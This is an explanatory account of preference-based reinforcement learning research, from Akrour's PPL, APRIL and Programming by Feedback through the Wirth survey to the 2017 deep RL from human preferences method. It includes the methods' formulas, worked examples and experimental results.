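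The main test was a maze. The simulated robot had eight infrared sensors with a range of 6 cm, so its readings were the same everywhere away from the walls. The program preferred the run that got closer to the goal or reached it sooner, and declared a tie if the difference was small. With PPL, the robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average. It needed 140 when there was no learned score and the expert judged every candidate policy.

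In another test, two robots with the same policy had to explore an arena together. The criterion was the number of floor tiles that either robot explored while the other was nearby. Most policies let the robots wander apart, so there was little to learn from at first. The learned score reduced the number of judgments by a factor of about ten.

Both tasks also included novelty search, which ignores the expert and always tries whatever differs most from its earlier attempts. It did worse than asking the expert about every candidate. But on a four-by-four grid, which was small enough for undirected exploration to succeed, novelty search found an optimal policy after 20 steps, while PPL took about 30. PPL was better at building on its success, and found about 25 optimal policies in the first 100 steps, while novelty search found two.

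The description of behaviour was essential. When the program instead learned a score from the neural network's weights, the score did not reduce the number of judgments needed in the maze. Choosing the first two runs carefully made almost no difference.

The number of judgments understates how much work the method would require on a physical robot. The robot has to carry out a policy to determine which clusters that policy visits, and in the maze it tried 70 policies between one demonstration and the next. Reaching the goal after 39 demonstrations therefore took well over 2,000 runs of up to 2,000 time steps each. The expert doesn't have to watch these runs, but they take time and wear out the robot. Time and wear were among Knox and Stone's reasons for developing TAMER.

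### APRIL and the choice of queries

The exploration term was a rule of thumb that rewarded any unfamiliar behaviour, even when there was no chance that the expert would like it. *APRIL* (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning; Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) replaced it with a criterion from research on product recommendations. "Active" means that the learner chooses its own queries. APRIL also simplified the expert's task, since the expert now had to compare each new run only with the best one so far.

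The criterion is called the expected utility of selection. After a few judgments, many different sets of weights are still consistent with what the expert has said. For each of them, one can calculate the score of a new behaviour $u$ and of the best earlier behaviour $u^*$. Whichever scores higher is the one the expert would keep if those weights were right. The criterion is the average of this higher score over all consistent weights:

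$$\mathrm{EUS}(u) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\max(w\cdot u,\; w\cdot u^*)\big].$$

Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible, and the best behaviour so far scores 5 under both. A cautious variation scores 5.5 under both. A bolder candidate scores 9 under one and 1 under the other, so its average is 5, below the cautious one's. But if the expert dislikes the bold candidate, the robot has wasted only one query and can go back to the old behaviour, which still scores 5. The bold candidate's expected utility of selection is therefore the average of 9 and 5, which is 7, against 5.5 for the cautious one, so the rule picks the bold candidate.

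The learner could choose a query more directly by looking one step ahead. For each possible answer, it would work out the best behaviour it could then find, and it would ask the question with the best expected result. This means solving two further optimisation problems for every query it considers. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) showed that under very general assumptions the much simpler criterion leads to the same choice, so the best set of products to ask a customer about is also the best set to recommend. *Programming Markovian Policies by Human Feedback* (Akrour, 2024) attributes this to diversity, since a good set of recommendations must contain different kinds of items, and a choice between different items is also informative.

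Even the simpler criterion requires an average over every consistent set of weights, which is too much computation when there are hundreds of clusters. APRIL makes two approximations. It first runs the ranking support vector machine twice, once as if the expert had preferred the new run and once as if the expert had preferred the old one. This gives two sets of weights, $w^+$ and $w^-$, each of which represents all the weights consistent with that answer. APRIL then estimates how likely each answer is from the quantity $F$ that the support vector machine minimises. A large $F$ means that the answer is hard to reconcile with the earlier judgments. The criterion becomes

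$$\frac{1}{F(w^+)}\, w^+\!\cdot u \;+\; \frac{1}{F(w^-)}\, w^-\!\cdot u^*,$$

averaged over several runs of the policy if its behaviour varies.

The candidate with the third cluster, (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), shows how APRIL differs from PPL. PPL would have given the new cluster a weight of zero and relied on the exploration term to get the robot there. APRIL accounts for both possible answers before querying the expert. The hard-margin solution gives the cluster a weight of 2 if the expert prefers the candidate to (0.2, 0.8, 0), and −0.67 if not. The corresponding values of $1/F$ are about 0.17 and 0.32, so APRIL treats rejection as nearly twice as likely as approval.

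Akrour and colleagues first checked the approximation on artificial ranking problems with 10 to 100 dimensions. It came close to an estimate based on 10,000 sampled sets of weights, but became less accurate as the number of dimensions rose. They then compared APRIL with Abbeel and Ng's inverse reinforcement learning on two standard problems, averaging over 101 repetitions. The inverse method started with an expert's demonstration, while APRIL received one bit of information per run, indicating whether that run was better than the best so far.

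In Mountain Car, which Knox and Stone had also used, the inverse method found an optimal policy after 7 rounds on average. APRIL took 15 rounds to match it, and CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, did not match it in the time allowed.

The other problem was a simulated cancer treatment, similar to the one Cheng and colleagues had used in 2011. Each month for a year, the policy chose a dose between 0 and 1. A higher dose shrank the tumour but made the treatment more toxic. The inverse method solved this problem in its second round, and APRIL again took about 15 judgments to catch up. Akrour and his co-authors suggested that the problem was easy for the inverse method because much of the demonstration took place in the ideal state, with no tumour and no toxicity.

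Fifteen yes-or-no answers are very few, but a program generated them, as in 2011. In the cancer problem, it chose the treatment with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity at the end of the year. That sum fixes the trade-off between a drug's effect and its toxicity in advance, which preferences were supposed to make unnecessary. The experiment shows that APRIL can find a policy that does well on a hidden formula, but it doesn't test whether doctors could compare treatments consistently enough to replace that formula.

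### A robot trained by its designers

APRIL assumed that the expert never makes a mistake. In 2013 the same three researchers, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, tried preference learning on a real robot and found that this assumption hardly held. They described the trial in *Interactive Robot Education* and *On-board Robot Interactive Training*.

The robot was an e-puck, a small wheeled machine with a low-resolution camera. It had to approach another robot whose lights were on, as a first step towards docking with it. The researchers reduced the camera image to 16 states, 15 for different distances and angles to the lights and one for "nothing in sight". After each run of 80 time steps, a researcher activated the robot's front sensors if the run was better than the previous best, the rear sensors if it was worse, or the side sensors if the two were about equal. They had added the third option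 because some pairs of runs were equally bad.

In all five trials, the robot found a policy that reached the goal after five judgments. In one trial, the researcher mistakenly preferred a run that spent much less time at the goal. The weight for "nothing in sight" then rose above all the others and the robot's behaviour got worse, but it recovered one round later. Five trials of an easy task, judged by the people who designed the algorithm, are little evidence of how well it works with other users. They do show that even an expert can make a mistake within five judgments.

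In a simulated test in the same work, a program was set to favour whichever run reached the goal square of a grid first. After 60 judgments, only 75 per cent of the trials had produced the target behaviour. Akrour and colleagues thought that their numerical approximation was too coarse and that the preferences had caused excessive exploration. The program should have favoured runs that stayed at the goal. A criterion for comparing behaviours can therefore be wrong in the same way as a hand-written reward.

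### Programming by Feedback

*Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) introduced a method that accounts for the expert's mistakes. It also had a broader purpose than training swarm robots, proposing a new way of programming in which a computer offers solutions and the user only says which is better. In their 2015 talk *Learning with the human in the loop*, Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer summed up the attraction as "No need to debug if you can just say: No!"

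The model assumes that people make mistakes when two behaviours are about equally good. Let $z$ be the true difference in utility between $u$ and $u'$. If it exceeds a threshold $\delta$ in either direction, the user always answers correctly. If it is smaller, the probability that the user prefers $u$ is

$$P(u \succ u') = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2\delta},$$

which is an even chance when there is no difference. The computer doesn't know $\delta$, so it assumes that any value between 0 and a maximum $M$ is equally likely and takes the average:

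$$P(u \succ u') = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{z}{2M}\left(1 + \ln\frac{M}{|z|}\right) \quad\text{for } 0<|z|<M.$$

A higher $M$ means a less reliable user. If two behaviours differ by 0.1, the model predicts a wrong answer about 12 per cent of the time when $M$ is 0.25 and about 33 per cent of the time when $M$ is 1. The threshold can change from one answer to the next, because if it were fixed, a single unusually bad mistake could make the computer permanently discard the correct weights.

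The computer keeps a probability for each set of weights, and all sets start out equally likely. After every answer, it multiplies each probability by how likely that answer would be if those weights were correct. It then searches for a new behaviour with a high expected utility of selection. To keep the search manageable, it ignores the possibility of mistaken answers when choosing what to show, and allows for it only when learning from the answer. Akrour and his co-authors proved that this lowers the expected utility of selection by no more than about $M/20$.

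The search uses ordinary reinforcement learning. In a problem with a fixed set of states, the weight of each state can serve as its reward, as Akrour and colleagues pointed out in 2013. The computer draws one plausible set of weights and finds the best policy for it. It then averages all the weights under which this policy would beat the best behaviour so far, and finds the best policy for that average. It repeats this until the expected utility of selection stops rising, usually in fewer than ten rounds, and starts again from ten different draws. Later deep-learning methods, including that of Christiano and colleagues, also learn a reward from preferences and then use it to learn a policy.

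### How the user's mistakes depend on the computer

In an experiment on a grid of 25 squares, *Programming by Feedback* varied how unreliable a simulated user was and how unreliable the computer assumed the user to be. As expected, the computer learned faster with a more reliable user. But a user of the same reliability made more mistakes when the computer had little confidence in the answers.

A computer that distrusts the user, expecting many mistakes, learns less from each answer, so its demonstrations improve little from one to the next. Poor demonstrations tend to be close in utility, which makes them hard to compare, and the user then makes more mistakes. Sebag and colleagues found that, in the short run, trusting a mildly unreliable user could even work better than distrusting a more reliable one.

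The test was favourable because the simulated user made mistakes according to the same model that the computer used. Sebag and colleagues noted that the test involved no psychological effects. They said that real people adapt to the machine, may be kind to it and often form their preferences only when asked. The model's threshold can vary to allow for preferences that change over time, but the model still treats a change of mind as an error about one fixed set of weights.

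### How few judgments were enough

The other experiments compared Programming by Feedback with a 2012 method by Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli, which learns a probability distribution over policies. Programming by Feedback needed two judgments on average to balance a pole on a moving cart, while the older method needed about 15. To keep a simulated bicycle upright, it needed about 15 judgments and the older method needed 20. A program again supplied the preferences in both tasks.

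The researchers also taught a Nao humanoid robot to reach a target posture, such as a raised hand. Averaged over five runs, this took 10 interactions with 13 possible states and 24 with 20 states. The 20-state version also required at least ten actions to reach the target, instead of five.

These totals leave out the data collected and the choices made before the first question. For the cart, the computer had already learned the effects of its actions from 33,000 recorded steps, and nine features chosen in advance described each run. For the Nao, it had recorded 1,000 random actions, and the robot's possible postures had been reduced to a short list. Such a list is much harder to make for a task that involves camera images or language.

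Akrour said in 2024 that PbRL methods based on deep learning needed more than 500 judgments, orders of magnitude more than the earlier methods that chose their queries actively. He considered this unrealistic to ask of a user. He also said that most research on preferences still relied on simulated users, which make experiments reproducible, and that little was known about how closely simulated users resemble real ones.

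## What can be learned from a comparison: the Wirth survey

By 2016, researchers in several countries had published methods for learning from preferences, each with its own assumptions and test problems. Christian Wirth and Johannes Fürnkranz, of the Technical University of Darmstadt, wanted to fit these methods into one framework. Their co-authors were Gerhard Neumann and Riad Akrour, who had by then moved to Darmstadt. They submitted the survey in December 2016, half a year before Christiano's group released its paper, and added that paper before the survey was published in December 2017.

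Wirth and colleagues compare fifteen methods. The expert judges trajectories in eleven of them, states in three, and actions in one. From these judgments, two methods learn a policy directly, two learn to predict which of two actions is better, and eleven learn a utility function.

### What the expert compares

An action preference compares actions in a single state. For example, when the gripper is above a glass, closing it may be better than moving it left. If the expert judges actions by their long-term results, the algorithm can take the preferred action in each state and only has to generalise to states that nobody has judged. But if the expert considers only immediate effects, the algorithm cannot combine the answers, because none of them shows whether a small gain in one state is worth a loss in another.

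A state preference compares two situations, such as a table with one plate left on it and a table with a broken glass. These comparisons connect distant parts of the task, but short-term judgments cause trouble here too. The comparisons don't show whether one visit to the best state is worth more than several visits to the second best. Turning them into a policy also requires knowing which actions lead to which states.

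With trajectory preferences, the algorithm has to solve the credit assignment problem, and the two trajectories have to begin in the same state. Otherwise, a robot that starts with two dirty plates will probably look better than one that starts with ten, regardless of their policies. Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could separate the quality of a policy from the effect of its starting state.

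### Learning a policy directly

Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, had the expert compare short segments instead of whole runs. The learner shows two segments that start from the same state, and the expert chooses the one closer to the desired behaviour. In most of their tests a segment lasted only 10 or 20 steps. They thought short segments would be easier to judge. Akrour's 2011 method could not use short segments, because it described a run by the share of time spent in each kind of situation, which takes a long run to estimate.

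The method considers a family of policies, each defined by a list of numbers $\theta$, and assumes that one of them is the policy the expert has in mind. It starts with a probability for every policy in the family and updates these probabilities after each answer. Let $d(\xi,\theta)$ be the average distance between a segment $\xi$ and the segments that policy $\theta$ would produce from the same starting state. To measure the distance between two segments, the program adds up the differences between their states and actions at each step. The probability that the expert prefers $\xi_1$ to $\xi_2$ is then

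$$P(\xi_1 \succ \xi_2 \mid \theta) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d(\xi_2,\theta)-d(\xi_1,\theta)}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals one half at zero, and $\sigma$ controls how often the expert makes mistakes.

For example, suppose that $\sigma$ is 1 and only two policies are possible, both equally likely. Segment A is at distance 2 from what the first policy would do, and segment B is at distance 3. For the second policy, the distances are reversed. If the expert prefers A, the probability of the first policy rises from 50 to 84 per cent. A second, equally strong answer in favour of the first policy raises it to 97 per cent.

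The updated probabilities have no simple formula when the family of policies is continuous. Wilson and his co-authors therefore drew a large sample of policies, using a random search that favours the probable ones, and kept the most probable policy in the sample.

They tested two ways of choosing questions. In "query by disagreement", the learner draws two policies according to their current probabilities and asks about them if they would behave differently enough from a given starting state. In "expected belief change", the learner generates many possible questions, calculates how far each answer would shift the probabilities, and asks the question with the largest expected shift. Expected belief change did slightly better on three of the four tasks but took about ten times as much computation.

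In Mountain Car, the learner needed more than 500 random questions to match the result of 50 questions chosen by expected belief change. Many policies in this task behave almost identically, so random questions often showed two segments that were hard to tell apart. Choosing questions this way made much less difference in the other two tasks with comparable published details. In Acrobot, where a two-part robot has to swing itself up into a handstand, 25 random questions were enough. In the bicycle task, every segment started close to balance, where a bad policy is easy to recognise.

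All the answers came from a program that, as Wirth and Fürnkranz noted in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Preliminary Survey* (2013), had explicit knowledge of the target policy. The program also measured closeness to that policy in the same way as the learner, which made the test favourable. A person might prefer a segment because it reaches the goal by an unexpected route, and the learner would wrongly infer that the person's own policy looks like that segment. Distance is also a poor measure in many tasks, since two camera images can differ in almost every pixel and still show the same scene.

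Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues (2014) avoided the distance function by ranking policies directly. Their method generates a set of policies, ranks them, keeps the best and creates variations of them, as in an evolutionary algorithm. One policy beats another if its runs win more than half of their comparisons with the other's runs.

This rule can go in circles. Suppose nine possible runs rank from 1 (worst) to 9 (best), and each of three policies produces three of them with equal probability:

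| Policy | Possible runs | Beats | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 4, 9 | B | 5 of 9 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | C | 5 of 9 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | A | 5 of 9 |

No policy in this example is the best. Busa-Fekete and colleagues borrowed a method from the theory of elections and counted how many rivals each policy beats. This count always ranks the members of the "Smith set", the smallest group whose members all beat every policy outside it, above the other policies. Here the Smith set contains all three policies, and they tie.

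The algorithm saves comparisons by no longer testing a policy once the results show with high confidence whether it belongs among the best. It still needs many comparisons, because each answer applies only to the two policies compared, and the expert has to start again for each new generation of policies.

### Learning which action is better

Cheng and colleagues and, a year later, Fürnkranz and colleagues changed an existing method, approximate policy iteration. That method starts with a random policy and a sample of states. In each state, a simulator tries every available action, follows the current policy afterwards and records the total reward. The simulator repeats this several times, and if one action is significantly better than all the others, the state and that action become a training example. A classifier learns from these examples to choose an action in any state. The classifier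 becomes the new policy, and the cycle starts again.

The method wastes much of its simulation. If two actions are equally good and both are far better than a third, it learns nothing from that state. Fürnkranz and his co-authors kept every pair of actions with a clear difference, even when neither was the best. They trained a separate classifier for each pair and combined the classifiers' votes.

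Suppose a cart can push left, push right or do nothing. In some state, the classifiers give left a score of 0.8 against doing nothing and 0.6 against right, and give doing nothing 0.3 against right. The other action in each pair gets 1 minus that score. Left then has 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 votes, right has 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 and doing nothing has 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, so the cart pushes left. With 17 actions there are 136 classifiers, one for each pair.

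They compared the two approaches on Mountain Car and on balancing a pole on a cart. In both tasks they divided the range of possible forces into 3, 5, 9 or 17 actions. The average share of sampled states that produced any training data was:

| Task | Number of actions | Best action only | All clear pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balancing | 3 | 59% | 74% |
| Pole balancing | 9 | 27% | 78% |
| Mountain Car | 3 | 32% | 45% |
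| Mountain Car | 9 | 15% | 54% |

As the number of actions grew, the original method found a successful policy less often, while the pairwise method's success rate stayed about the same. The preferences came from numeric rewards, so these results show that pairwise comparisons make better use of a simulator, but not that the method would work with a person. Each preference affects only one pair of actions in one state, and a person would have to supply a very large number of them.

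The cancer simulation was a better test of the case for preferences, because there Fürnkranz and his co-authors compared treatments using three rules instead of combining the goals into one number. An earlier study had needed four thresholds and eight scores to combine them, including the −60 for death. Under the three rules, a treatment in which the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies. If both patients die, the treatments are incomparable. If both survive, one treatment is better only if neither its peak toxicity nor its final tumour size is worse than the other's.

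The program trained on 1,000 simulated patients, choosing one of four doses each month for six months. On 200 new patients, the learned policy led to a lower death rate than random dosing or any of the four constant doses. It also achieved a combination of toxicity and tumour size that no random mixture of constant doses could match. However, the rules don't specify how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth. The policy still has to choose a dose, so its trade-off between the two resulted from the voting, and no doctor had approved it.

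### Learning a utility function

Akrour's first utility functions scored a run as a whole. A utility function can instead score each step and add the scores, so that any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise it like a reward. Wirth and colleagues favour step-by-step scores when there is no compact set of policies to search. These scores don't depend on how the environment reacts to actions, which often makes them simpler to learn and easier to reuse elsewhere.

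This assumes that the expert's judgment is a sum over steps. Suppose the expert minds if the robot picks up the same plate twice. No score for a single step can express this unless the state records which plates the robot has already picked up.

Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method of this kind. "Model-free" means that the algorithm neither knows nor tries to learn how the environment responds to actions. It repeats four steps:

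1. It fits a utility function to all the preferences collected so far.
2. It improves the policy according to that function.
3. It carries out ten runs with the new policy.
4. It asks the expert to compare the most promising new run with the best run so far.

The utility of a state is a weighted sum of features. In tasks with continuous states, the features measure how close the state is to each of several hundred states the agent has visited, so nobody has to decide which aspects of the task matter. One way to find the weights is a linear programme adapted from Ng and Russell's inverse reinforcement learning. It maximises the total difference in utility between preferred and rejected runs, counts a difference double when the rejected run has the higher utility, and keeps every weight between −1 and 1. The other way is to sample many sets of weights, favouring those that better explain the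 answers, and use either the best set or the average.

In the second step, the algorithm estimates the total future utility $Q(s,a)$ of each action and compares it with a baseline $V(s)$ for the state. The new policy is

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\eta}\right).$$

The algorithm sets $\eta$ so that the new policy stays within a fixed distance of the old one. If two actions are equally likely and their values are 0.5 above and 0.5 below the baseline, the better one's probability rises to 73 per cent when $\eta$ is 1 and to 98 per cent when $\eta$ is 0.25. Keeping each change small leaves the policy partly random for longer, so the runs stay varied enough to give the expert a real choice.

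The method asked one question per round, and two in the first. On a small grid it did better than Akrour's Programming by Feedback. In Acrobot, its median score after 15 rounds was −211.3, compared with −385.2 for an earlier method by Wirth and Fürnkranz. But few random runs reach the goal in this task, so the researchers made sure that every trial produced a preference within the first three rounds. The linear programme took less than 0.1 seconds to solve, while sampling took 80 to 150 seconds and wasn't consistently better.

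Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann concluded that random exploration is sufficient if the policy changes at the right pace, and that complicated rules for choosing questions might be unnecessary. This seems to contradict the Mountain Car result of Wilson and colleagues because the two studies used "random" differently. Wilson and colleagues chose random questions without using any earlier answers, whereas the 2016 method took its runs from a policy that had already learned from earlier answers, so its questions improved as the policy did.

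The preferences again came from known rewards, this time without errors, and the researchers left noisy answers for later work. In the doctoral thesis *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Wirth (2017) called noise the most substantial problem in dealing with human preferences.

### The choice of loss function

To fit a utility function, the algorithm needs a loss, a number that says how badly the function explains an answer. Let $d$ be the utility of the preferred run minus that of the rejected one. A positive $d$ means that the function agrees with the expert. The ranking support vector machine in Akrour's early methods uses the hinge loss, $\max(0, 1-d)$. The logistic loss is $\ln(1+e^{-d})$, and Christiano's group chose a version of it in 2017. Wirth and colleagues list several others, which treat the same differences quite differently:

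| Loss | $d=-5$ | $d=-1$ | $d=0.2$ | $d=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 (counts errors) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hinge | 6 | 2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Linear, errors doubled | 10 | 2 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Logistic | 5.01 | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.13 |
| Cumulative normal ($\sigma=1$) | 8.50 | 1.43 | 0.59 | 0.08 |

The number of errors is the most direct measure, but it is hard to minimise because a small change in the weights usually leaves it the same. The hinge loss is zero for a pair once the difference reaches 1. The linear loss, which the 2016 linear programme uses, keeps falling as the difference grows, so a very large difference in one pair can make up for an error in another.

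With the logistic loss, the difference also determines the model's probability that the expert will choose the better run. That probability is 55 per cent at a difference of 0.2 and 88 per cent at a difference of 2.

This matters when the expert is inconsistent. Suppose someone compares the same two runs ten times and prefers the first run nine times. Leaving aside any limit on the weights, the hinge loss is lowest at a utility difference of 1, whether the person prefers the first run nine times or only six. The logistic loss is lowest at 2.20 for nine times and 0.41 for six, so the utility function reflects how often the answers disagree. The linear loss gives a difference of 0 for six times, but for nine it pushes the difference as high as the weights allow.

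A lower loss for the utility function doesn't guarantee a better policy. Wirth and colleagues point out that the utility function only has to fit the expert's answers, while the policy's performance also depends on the environment, and that the relation between the utility function's loss and the policy's loss is generally unclear.

### How far the methods had got

Researchers had tested nearly all the methods on the same few small problems, such as Mountain Car, pole balancing and the bicycle. The best methods typically needed between 5 and 40 preferences to find an optimal policy. But in most of these tests, the preferences came from a program that compared the two runs' known rewards and chose the run with the higher one. Fatigue does not affect such a program's choices, and they are consistent unless researchers deliberately add errors.

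Annotated chess games contain a large number of real human judgments. In work published in 2012 and 2015, Wirth and Fürnkranz used the annotators' symbols in databases of professional games. If one position had the symbol for a decisive advantage and another the symbol for a slight one, the program recorded a preference for the first. It learned a utility function for positions and chose the move that led to the position with the highest utility.

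The results came close to those of a nearly optimal utility function designed by hand. The best result required 2.12 million preferences, even though the program described each position with only 15 features chosen in advance. The preferences came from existing annotations, so they required no extra labeling. Wirth and colleagues recommend this approach where large amounts of noisy data are easy to get, and suggest refining the result with another method if the policy must be optimal.

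Few studies used physical robots. Kupcsik, Hsu and Lee (2016), in *Learning Dynamic Robot-to-Human Object Handover from Human Feedback*, taught a robot arm with a three-fingered hand to pass a water bottle to someone sitting, walking or running. People do this well but can't easily say what makes a handover smooth, so a reward function would be hard to write.

The robot's controller had seven adjustable numbers, which determined when it began to follow the person's hand, how stiff the arm was and how readily the fingers let go. After a handover, the person could say whether it was better than the previous one, give it a mark from 1 to 10, or do both. Kupcsik and colleagues considered marks more informative and comparisons easier to give. Their reward model combined the two, assuming that similar settings should receive similar rewards when the person's hand moves at a similar speed. The program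 could then estimate the reward for thousands of settings without handing over another bottle.

Averaged over five trials, the handovers improved steadily and levelled off after about 80 policy updates. Wirth and colleagues could not determine how many preferences this had taken or how far the result was from the best possible. They also doubted that the approach would work for a policy with many more parameters, because this type of reward model would need far more data.

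Ashesh Jain and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks, mostly in simulation. Their 35 tasks included moving a knife near a person and carrying a glass of water past a laptop. The robot proposed five trajectories, and the user picked the best or supplied a correction. An expert had separately scored 2,100 trajectories to check the learned ranking. After 20 rounds of feedback, the ranking's top choice averaged between 0.78 and 0.93, depending on the type of task, where 1 is perfect. The method worked without a policy with few parameters but relied on a list of trajectory features made in advance.

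### The unsolved problems

Wirth and colleagues considered the complexity of the learning problem the most serious obstacle. Existing methods needed either many preferences or a short, well-chosen description of the task. Writing that description takes expert knowledge and may be impossible for some tasks. Preferences cost money even when the people giving them need no training. Many methods also requested a preference for every pair of runs they generated, even though asking a person usually costs more than running the robot again.

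Researchers had no agreed way to tell which method was best. They changed the standard problems by adding noise or removing the conditions that end a run, and they described the states differently. Even when two papers used the same task, their results were usually not comparable.

Other problems came from assumptions that most methods shared. Almost none could handle runs that the expert considered incomparable, such as a more effective treatment and a less toxic one. Every preference counted equally, so a choice between two harmless runs had the same weight as a choice between a safe run and one that wrecked the robot. Wirth and colleagues suggested giving more weight to preferences about dangerous runs, but no existing method could limit how bad the worst outcome could be.

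Wirth and his colleagues hoped that preferences would eventually let people without technical training use reinforcement learning. They saw promise in deep neural networks for larger tasks. The survey's only example of using such networks was the method of Christiano's group, which needed several hundred preferences or more.

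## The 2017 algorithm and which parts of it were new

By 2017 deep reinforcement learning could train a neural network to play Atari games from screen images, but it needed a score to learn from and hundreds or thousands of hours of play. People could not judge that much play themselves. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore asked people about less than 1 per cent of the agent's behaviour. They trained a reward model on the answers and used its predictions as the reward for everything the agent did. In an Atari run of 50 million steps, for example, people compared 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips, a total of 275,000 steps, or 0.55 per cent of the run.

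### Three processes running at once

The method trains a policy and a reward model, both of them neural networks, through three processes:

1. The agent acts in the game or simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy so that it collects more of the predicted reward.
2. A program cuts pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person, who compares them.
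3. Another program adjusts the reward model to fit the answers.

In most earlier methods, the learner produced a run, waited for the judgment and then continued. The 2017 algorithm runs its processes asynchronously, so the agent keeps playing while the person decides.

Each clip lasts one to two seconds. The person can choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the program discards pairs marked "can't tell". People needed three to five seconds per answer on average.

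Questions are most frequent at the start of training. On Atari, the first 500 use clips of an untrained agent acting at random. The rate then falls roughly in proportion to $5/(T+5)$, where $T$ is the number of frames so far in millions, so it halves after 5 million frames and drops to a tenth after 45 million. The early answers make the reward model usable soon, and the later ones cover new situations that the agent reaches as it improves. Because the agent's behavior keeps changing, the Atari reward model trains only on the latest 3,000 answers.

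### From a comparison to a reward

The reward model gives a number $\hat r(o_t,a_t)$ to what the agent observes and does at each step $t$. (On Atari, it uses the last four images and ignores the action.) Let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sums of these numbers over the two clips. The predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

$$\hat P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 as a way to estimate scores from paired comparisons. Christiano and his co-authors liken it to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings gives the probability that one player beats the other.

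Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second. The probability that the person prefers the first is then

$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1} = \frac{7.39}{7.39+2.72} \approx 0.731.$$

The method also assumes a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, which lowers the probability to

$$0.9 \times 0.731 + 0.1 \times 0.5 \approx 0.708.$$

The program measures the error of this prediction with the cross-entropy loss,

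$$-\big[\mu_1 \ln \hat P(1 \succ 2) + \mu_2 \ln \hat P(2 \succ 1)\big],$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are 1 and 0 if the person chose the first clip, 0 and 1 if the person chose the second, and one half each for a tie. In the example, the loss is $-\ln 0.708 \approx 0.345$ if the person chose the first clip and $-\ln 0.292 \approx 1.231$ if the person chose the second. Training changes the weights of the network to make the sum of these losses as small as possible.

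The allowance for random answers matters little when the two sums are close, but a lot when they are far apart. Suppose the reward model rates one clip 5 points higher and the person hits the wrong key. Without the allowance, the loss would be 5.01, and the network would have to distort its rewards to fit the mistake. The allowance reduces the loss to 2.88 and keeps it from exceeding 3.00 however large the difference. Akrour's Programming by Feedback assumed that people make mistakes only when two behaviours are about equally good. Christiano's group assumed instead that some mistakes have nothing to do with how hard the choice is.

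The loss depends only on the two sums, so a single answer doesn't show which moment of a clip mattered. The network can learn this only from many comparisons, by finding what the preferred clips have in common. The answers also don't determine the average reward. Both clips are equally long, so adding 10 to the reward of every step doesn't change the loss. The program therefore rescales the rewards to an average of zero and a fixed standard deviation before the agent uses them.

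### Several reward models and the choice of questions

The method trains three reward models, each on its own random sample of the answers, and the agent receives the average of their rescaled predictions as its reward. To keep each model from memorising its answers, the program holds out about 37 per cent of them and penalises large weights just enough to keep the loss on the held-out answers between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the training answers.

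The three models also help select the questions. The program draws ten times as many pairs of clips as it needs, has each model predict the person's choice, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the models put the probability that the first clip wins at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the pair is a good candidate. If all three put it at 0.5, the program skips the pair. The models all predict a hard choice, so the person's answer would probably add little.

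Christiano and colleagues called this a crude approximation. They would have preferred to estimate how useful each answer would be, and cited Akrour and colleagues' 2012 paper introducing APRIL, which was more refined than the 2017 method in this respect.

### Training the policy

Any reinforcement learning algorithm can train a policy using the reward model's output, but this reward keeps changing as new answers come in. Christiano's group therefore chose policy gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and had worked with changing rewards before.

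"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used A2C (advantage actor-critic) for Atari, with 16 copies of the game running in parallel. For the simulated robots it used TRPO (trust region policy optimization), which keeps each new policy close to the old one. Wirth and colleagues note that TRPO works much like the update in Wirth's 2016 method.

Both algorithms ran with their usual settings, except for one change to TRPO. TRPO normally lets the policy become less random as training goes on, which is harmful if the reward changes after the agent has stopped trying anything new. Christiano and his co-authors therefore adjusted the bonus for staying random. The method does not depend on these two algorithms. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) used a learner based on DQN, which estimates the return of each action.

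### Who answered the questions

The experiments covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, each with a reward function hidden from the agent. Christiano's group also removed less obvious hints about the reward. They blacked out the score on the Atari screen and the speedometer in the racing game Enduro. They also kept episodes going after a robot fell over or a player died, because an ending alone can reveal that something went wrong.

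The answers came from contractors, from the researchers themselves or from a program that compared the true rewards of the two clips:

| Experiment | Who answered | Answers per task | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six robot tasks | Contractors | 700 | 1 |
| Two robot tasks (Reacher and Cheetah) | One of the researchers | 700 | 1 |
| Seven Atari games | Contractors | 5,500 | 1 |
| Backflip, one-legged running, keeping level in Enduro | The researchers | 800 to about 1,300 | Not stated |
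| Robot tasks, for comparison | Program | 350, 700 or 1,400 | 5 |
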